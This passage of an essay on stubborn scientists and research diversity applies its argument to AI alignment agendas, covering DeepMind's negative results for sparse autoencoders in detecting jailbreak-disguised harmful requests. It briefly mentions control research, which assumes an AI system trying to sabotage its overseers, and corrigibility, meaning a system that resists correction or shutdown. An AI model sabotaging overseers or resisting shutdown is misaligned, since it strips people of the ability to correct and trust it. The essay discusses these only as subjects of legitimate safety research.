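The subfield's growth after the scientist's death came mostly from people who had done little or no work in it before, rather than from the scientist's rivals within it. These newcomers, who were not necessarily young, worked on the subfield's central questions, but they drew on more recent research from outside it and mostly did not cite its earlier papers.

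The scientists' ages at death also fit Planck's principle poorly. When Azoulay and colleagues separated the deaths by age, those of the youngest scientists accounted for most of the effect, while the effect for the oldest was small and uncertain. If ageing opponents were the obstacle to new ideas, the deaths of the oldest scientists should have had the largest effect.

Direct obstruction is also an unlikely explanation. Only three of the 452 scientists had sat on a federal grant-review panel in the last five years of their lives, and another three had edited a journal. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. Papers by non-collaborators rose by 13 per cent after the death of a scientist with above-median citations, but by only 4 per cent after the death of one with fewer. The gap was larger when the scientists were divided by funding, with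 rises of 18 and 1 per cent.

Outsiders might also have stayed away because they had little chance of credit for solving a problem that a brilliant competitor with a large laboratory was likely to solve first. In line with this, the increase was larger where the dead scientist had written a bigger share of the subfield's papers. But if newcomers had only been waiting to finish her work, they would presumably have cited it, and the number of papers that did not cite her grew about twice as much as the number that did. Both reasons may have kept outsiders away, and neither requires the scientist to have been stubborn.

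Her colleagues could still make entry harder after she died. Outsiders' output rose less in subfields whose members often wrote papers together, and in those whose papers closely resembled one another. The increase was 7 per cent in the subfields with the most similar papers and 22 per cent in the others. Output also seems not to have risen where more of her co-authors had sat on grant-review panels, though that estimate is very uncertain. These comparisons show only correlations, because close-knit subfields may differ from others in many ways, but they suggest that a centralized community can keep out new approaches even after its central scientist dies.

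It is harder to say whether science gained from the newcomers. They published no more in total than before, so their new papers replaced work they would have done elsewhere. Their results also did not generally overturn what the subfield had believed. In an earlier working paper, Azoulay and colleagues wrote that star scientists tend to keep their dominant position "a bit too long". They do not draw that conclusion in the published version, and they add that control over a young field might help its members build on shared methods.

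### Stubbornness on the margin and in power

Lykoudis and Werbos could not have kept anyone out of their fields. If they had been less stubborn, their colleagues would have lost a source of evidence and gained nothing. But a scientist who controls grants, jobs or journals can affect what other people test, so her stubbornness may on balance reduce the variety of what gets tested.

The bandit models leave out this difference because no scientist in them has power over another. The central member of Zollman's wheel sees more results than anyone else, and more people see hers, but she can't stop a colleague from testing a theory. In Holman and Bruner's model, the drug company can mislead doctors but can't forbid them to prescribe the better drug.

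In the earlier deduction, a community of seven with one permanent holdout for each theory wastes only a seventh of its tests. But if the holdout for B, the worse theory, also controls the funding and refuses every application to test A, all seven scientists test B forever and waste every test.

Partial control is nearly as bad. The lone holdout for A in that deduction needed about 1,200 rounds to establish a clear difference between the theories. If she got funding for A in only one round out of ten and had to work on B in the others, she would need about 10,100 rounds, slightly more than Zollman's entire simulation ran. She would face this delay even if nobody banned work on A and every published result were honest.

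Reputation can have a similar effect without anyone intending it. Nintil notes that grant reviewers may rely on an applicant's standing in the field, in which case a newcomer struggles to get the grants she needs to build a reputation. Nintil argues that any such bias at the US National Institutes of Health is against newcomers rather than young people, since nearly 16 per cent of applicants in the agency's new-investigator category were over 55. A scientist who moves into a neglected area in mid-career may therefore face the same obstacle as a recent graduate.

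Power can also protect an unpopular theory. As a Harvard professor, Daly could defend continental drift when a junior geologist might have had to give it up. The fall in output among the dead scientists' co-authors also suggests this, because work that had depended on a powerful supporter shrank after she died. If her approach was the better one, the subfield lost the best advocate for it as well as a gatekeeper.

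Advice to be more stubborn could therefore have very different results depending on who takes it. Established scientists can follow it most easily because they have secure posts and their own funding, but they are also likely to have built their careers on the prevailing theory. A junior scientist who supports a rival theory can help the community most by holding out, but she usually also risks the most. Unless institutions protect her, a general tolerance of stubbornness will probably help the majority's theory more than its rivals.

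### Attention in large fields

It may be hard for a new idea to enter a large field even when no one person dominates it. Chu and Evans studied this in *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (2021), using 90 million papers from many disciplines. According to an immunologist's summary in *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*, they argue that as a field publishes more, it becomes "ossified" (the immunologist's word), with new papers attracting relatively fewer citations and established work becoming harder to challenge.

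This matters because the models assume that everybody reads a shared result. According to the same article, the number of papers published in most disciplines has grown about 16-fold in fifty years. If a field grows from 1,000 papers a year to 16,000, and a scientist still reads 200 of them chosen at random, her chance of reading any particular paper falls from 20 per cent to just over 1 per cent. She probably won't choose at random, and if she picks papers that others already cite, she is even less likely to come across a holdout's results.

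A field can therefore look like a complete network, with every result available to everyone, while most results reach hardly anyone. Scientists in a crowded field may all read the same few famous papers and miss different parts of the rest. Their opinions would then stay similar while they saw little new evidence, so this uneven reading does not restore the benefits of Zollman's cycle. A stubborn scientist in such a field could test the neglected theory for years without changing anyone's estimate of it.

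### What publications cannot show

Publications record what people work on, which is not always what they believe. An outsider who enters a subfield after its leader dies may have doubted the leader's approach for twenty years, or may never have thought about it. Her papers look the same in either case. A former co-author who stops publishing there may have done so because she lost her laboratory, and may still think the approach is right. Azoulay and colleagues can show that people moved into or out of a subfield, but they did not measure whether anyone changed their mind.

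Following one scientist over a whole career does not solve this problem. *Chaining and the temporal dynamics of scientists' publishing behaviour* mentions that Newton worked on optics before he turned to motion and gravity, but that change of subject does not show whether he had given up a view about light. A geologist could also accept plate tectonics and go on mapping the same mountains, so that her view changed but her subject did not. The research on Darwin's theory avoided this difficulty by using written opinions, but reading what 78 scientists wrote takes much longer than counting millions of papers.

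Publication records also leave out unpublished work. A count of ulcer papers would not include Lykoudis's results, grant applications that reviewers turned down, or experiments that students decided not to risk. If powerful scientists do suppress rival theories, much of the evidence will be the absence of papers that would otherwise have been published. The study of early deaths avoids this problem by showing what people publish after a subfield's leader dies, but only in subfields that somebody still wanted to enter.

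## Committed research agendas in AI alignment

Some approaches to AI alignment have so few researchers that they could end if one or two people left. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems act as people intend, including future systems that may be more capable than the people overseeing them. They disagree about what makes this difficult, and so about what to work on. A research agenda is a programme of work built on one view of the problem and its solution.

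Models of stubborn scientists were developed with other fields in mind, mostly medicine. The claim that committed researchers help alignment by keeping alternatives alive therefore rests on analogy, and its strength depends on how closely alignment research resembles the models.

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the third in an annual series, describes dozens of agendas and estimates how many full-time researchers most of them have:

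| Agenda | Main idea | Estimated researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Iterative alignment | Keep adjusting existing models until they behave well | More than 500 |
| Reverse engineering | Work out the algorithms inside a neural network | 100–200 |
| Sparse coding | Break a network's internal activity into recognizable concepts | 50–100 |
| Control | Get useful work from an AI system that may be trying to sabotage it | 5–50 |
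| Natural abstractions | Explain how minds form concepts and how to translate between them | 1–10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Build a mathematical theory of agents that covers both humans and AI | 3 |
| Agent foundations | Clarify what agency, goals and decisions are | No estimate |

These figures are rough. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and say they are not specialists in most of the topics and mostly capture work that is already clear enough to write a paper about. They therefore probably miss some of the least developed alternatives. Even so, the imbalance is large. The estimates for eight theoretical agendas add up to between 14 and 73 people, some of whom may be counted more than once. At least 18 agendas in the whole review have ten people or fewer.

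### How Google DeepMind revised its agenda

Sparse coding belongs to interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations, and a single number rarely corresponds to anything a person would recognize. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each list as a combination of patterns from a large dictionary:

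*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ

Here *x* is the list of activations, each *d* is a fixed pattern, and each *f* is the strength of that pattern in a particular text. Nearly all the strengths are zero. Researchers hoped that each pattern, or feature, would stand for one concept, so that they could see when a model was using, for example, the concept of deception.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team said in an early progress update that its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to larger models and to study their basic science. In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) then tested whether this work was proving useful. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious tasks, they should already make something new possible.

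They chose the task of detecting harmful requests, including those disguised by jailbreaks, which are wordings that get around a model's safety training. The standard tool for this is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of all the activations, with weights learned from labelled examples. The team compared it with probes that could use only a few of the autoencoder's features. They expected these probes not to pick up accidental patterns in the training examples, and so to work better on unfamiliar jailbreaks. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts, then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

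The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe with one autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. A probe with about 20 features could fit them, but it did clearly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

Smith and colleagues found this disheartening but did not think it was enough to change course. They changed course because other researchers had reported similar failures and because clear successes were rare after so much work. This resembles the inertia in Frey and Šešelja's model, where scientists wait until a rival theory has been ahead for some time before switching.

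However, the other failures were not entirely independent evidence. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could match autoencoders on several tasks, but two of the paper's five authors were also on the DeepMind team. Their work does show that people can severely test a method they favour. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they admit that "we really wanted SAEs to win". Promising results had repeatedly misled them, and the autoencoders' advantage disappeared each time they looked hard for a strong simple method.

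DeepMind's team moved to other topics in interpretability, where much of its expertise was still useful. It kept autoencoders as a tool, partly because they had exposed flaws in its own dataset, and said it might return to researching them if someone made progress on the main problems.

DeepMind's decision did not end the agenda either. Arb Research's 2025 review lists 44 publications on sparse coding. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew, and found that the autoencoders recovered only 9 per cent of those features. Dozens of other researchers were still working on the method, so its survival did not depend on DeepMind continuing with it.

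### Agent foundations and the fear of crowding

Agent foundations is a mathematical and philosophical agenda that far fewer people work on. Its researchers study questions such as what it means for a system to have goals, and whether a system that modifies itself can keep them. They hope to find out what any safe and highly capable AI would have to be like, whatever technology it used. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) set out this agenda in 2014, and some researchers still pursue it even though language models have since become the main subject of alignment research.

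John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) defends committed research agendas and attacks the rest of the field. Wentworth, who works on natural abstractions, argues that most alignment researchers choose problems on which they can easily make progress instead of the ones most likely to decide whether advanced AI is safe. He compares them to a drunk who has lost his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see better there. He had hoped that the field would settle on a good shared framework and make faster progress, but now calls this hope "basically dead".

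In Zollman's model, scientists leave a theory because its results look poor. If Wentworth is right, a difficult agenda can lose people even without evidence against it, because other work produces results sooner. Stubborn researchers could keep such an agenda going, but their stubbornness would do little to attract newcomers.

Researchers who favour experiments reasonably reply that experiments became more informative once there were capable models to run them on, so the move away from theory may have been a sensible response to new opportunities. Theorists accuse them of choosing the more comfortable work, and they in turn suspect theorists of preferring enjoyable speculation to the drudgery of experiments and of being reluctant to write off years of work.

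A researcher whom MIRI once supported, commenting on *The Field of AI Alignment*, credits MIRI with important progress in agent foundations but says it was something of an echo chamber and paid too little attention to earlier research. In a bandit model, a useful holdout keeps reading everyone else's results, and by this account MIRI didn't read enough of them. The commenter also thinks that when MIRI became very pessimistic, many people concluded that the whole approach was hopeless. An agenda closely identified with one organization can therefore lose support when that organization becomes pessimistic, even if nobody has found new evidence against the agenda.

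### Motivated reasoning among committed researchers

Critics of commitment worry that it harms researchers' judgement. Seth Herd (2026), in *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, argues that people in alignment are often too confident, partly because beliefs that suit their careers, identities or friendships are more comfortable to hold. Herd studied such biases as a neuroscientist before moving to alignment in 2022. He cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who agreed that expert intuition is reliable only in a regular environment where experts get plenty of practice and quick, clear feedback. Researchers get almost no feedback on the largest questions about advanced AI.

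Herd shows how much an answer can depend on how someone frames the question. Joe Carlsmith described six steps that must all happen for AI to cause a catastrophe, and in 2021 put the risk at about 5 per cent, raising this to more than 10 per cent by May 2022. Nate Soares described three conditions that must all hold for things to go well, and put the risk above 90 per cent. If a reader gave every item on both lists a 50 per cent chance, the risk would be 1.6 per cent on the first list (0.5⁶) and 87.5 per cent on the second (1 − 0.5³). Neither Carlsmith nor Soares reasoned this crudely, but the example shows that even a careful person can lean towards an answer before seeing any evidence, because of how they framed the question.

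Herd also estimates how biases add up. For a fairly careful scientist, he supposes that they multiply the odds on a favoured belief by 1.25 through the choice of framing, 1.1 through the selection of evidence, 1.12 through its evaluation and 1.1 through memory. He then applies the same four factors again for the influence of trusted colleagues:

(1.25 × 1.1 × 1.12 × 1.1)² ≈ 2.9

He lowers this to 2.3 because the biases do not always push in the same direction. A belief that deserves a probability of 50 per cent then ends up at about 70 per cent.

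Most of that effect comes from guesses, as Herd says. He found no usable measurements for framing and only limited ones for social influence. Keeping only the other three factors, with the same kind of reduction, raises the belief to about 56 per cent. The studies behind his figures mostly tested students or paid online participants, often on political questions. His argument that biases can accumulate in a field with weak feedback is plausible, but nobody has measured how much they distort alignment research.

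Some of his readers objected that strong confidence can be justified when a person thoroughly understands the arguments on every side. One suggested that researchers should develop several conflicting views of the problem, including views that do not currently guide their decisions. This is close to Laudan's distinction between pursuing a theory and accepting it.

### Agendas as declared bets

Many alignment agendas already state their assumptions, so a researcher can work on one without believing that its assumptions are true. Control researchers, for example, assume that an AI system is trying to undermine its overseers, and ask how to get useful work from it anyway. They need not think this likely, just as an engineer who designs a fire escape need not expect a fire. In Arb Research's summary, iterative alignment starts from nearly the opposite position, since it assumes, among other things,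 that models will find it hard to deceive people without practice.

For many of the agendas, Arb Research also records whether the work aims at an average, pessimistic or worst case. The reviewers chose these labels, which do not show how confident the researchers themselves are. But the labels make it easier to treat a disagreement about agendas as a division of labour, in which different researchers prepare for different possible futures.

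The company AE Studio specializes in neglected approaches. About 15 people there look for such approaches in any agenda and build early versions of them. They resemble Santana's mules, who lean towards theories that few others have taken up, more than they resemble holdouts for a single theory.

### Where the bandit models fit

In a bandit problem, only people who work on a theory produce evidence about it. This is partly true of alignment. Mathematicians will find theorems about agents only if they look for them. But DeepMind tested autoencoders and linear probes on the same prompts, and learned that linear probes worked better than it had expected. When two methods are meant to do the same job, one team can test both, and neither method needs a committed advocate. Agent foundations and sparse coding could not be compared in this way.

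The theories in the models are also rivals, and the community should eventually adopt one of them, but many alignment agendas could work together. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes separate priorities for specifying what a system should do, building it and verifying that it works as specified. Progress on one doesn't make the others unnecessary.

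Several methods may also be safer than one. Suppose three safeguards each miss 10 per cent of dangerous actions. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.1 per cent of dangerous actions get past all three. If they always fail on the same actions, the second and third add nothing. Alignment researchers therefore have reason to want lasting variety, whereas Zollman counted a permanent division as a failure.

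Agendas that could work together still compete for people and money, and they are spread unevenly over the problems. The review's website, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, lists 24 agendas that address the difficulty of specifying human values but only six that address corrigibility, the problem of building a system that does not resist correction or shutdown. A committed researcher probably adds more variety by continuing to work on corrigibility than by defending one more approach to specifying values.

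Failure is harder to recognize in alignment research than in the models of scientific communities, where everybody counts the same successes. Smith and colleagues could not tell whether their autoencoder had missed the concept of harmful intent or the language model had no such concept. They also wrote that it is extremely hard to distinguish the flaws that researchers can fix from those they can't. The usual measure of progress is how well an autoencoder reconstructs a model's activations. According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, newer autoencoders had become better at this, but the improvement may be little evidence that they are useful in practice.

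This difficulty is worse for theorists. A colleague can find a mistake in a proof, but a correct theorem about idealized agents may still be irrelevant to the systems companies build. Supporters of agent foundations can always say the important result has not arrived yet, and outsiders have no simple way to check.

Researchers share a great deal, but they do not share everything. Arb Research used only public information and left out private documents and most informal discussion. Kantamneni and colleagues noted in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that there were surprisingly few negative results about autoencoders on practical tasks. Missing failures can make an agenda look much better than it is. If a method beat simpler ones in 30 per cent of tests, and researchers published every success but only a quarter of the failures, the published success rate would be

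0.30 / (0.30 + 0.25 × 0.70) ≈ 0.63

A committed researcher helps her field choose between agendas when she reports her failures as well as her successes. If she reports only her successes, she misleads the field, much as the drug company does in Holman and Bruner's model, even if every result she publishes is correct.

### How long the field can wait

Slow agreement is useful only if the field has time for it. Arb Research records that leaders of large AI companies have given dates between mid-2027 and 2035 for the full automation of AI research. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes capabilities as still growing exponentially and alignment as improving, but not enough to match the higher stakes. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) attributes the lack of a stable scientific consensus to the rapid pace of change.

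Suppose a quick community settles on an agenda after two years and is right 70 per cent of the time, while a stubborn one takes eight years and is right 90 per cent of the time. Under the earlier formula for the trade-off between speed and accuracy, the stubborn community catches up only after 14 years, which is later than any of the dates those leaders have given.

But that formula assumes that each year of work on the better option is equally useful. In alignment, much may depend on which methods are ready when companies first build systems that people cannot easily supervise. If the field were still divided then, it would have several less developed methods instead of a single well-developed one. That would be better if the favoured method turned out to be wrong, but worse if none of the methods was ready to use.

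Automation could also help small agendas. If AI systems do much of the research, a three-person agenda might advance quickly, provided its members have kept its questions and partial results well organized. The neural-network holdouts likewise kept working on ideas that needed much better computers. Someone would still have to judge the AI systems' output. In agent foundations, people could check the proofs more easily than they could decide whether the theorems apply to real AI.
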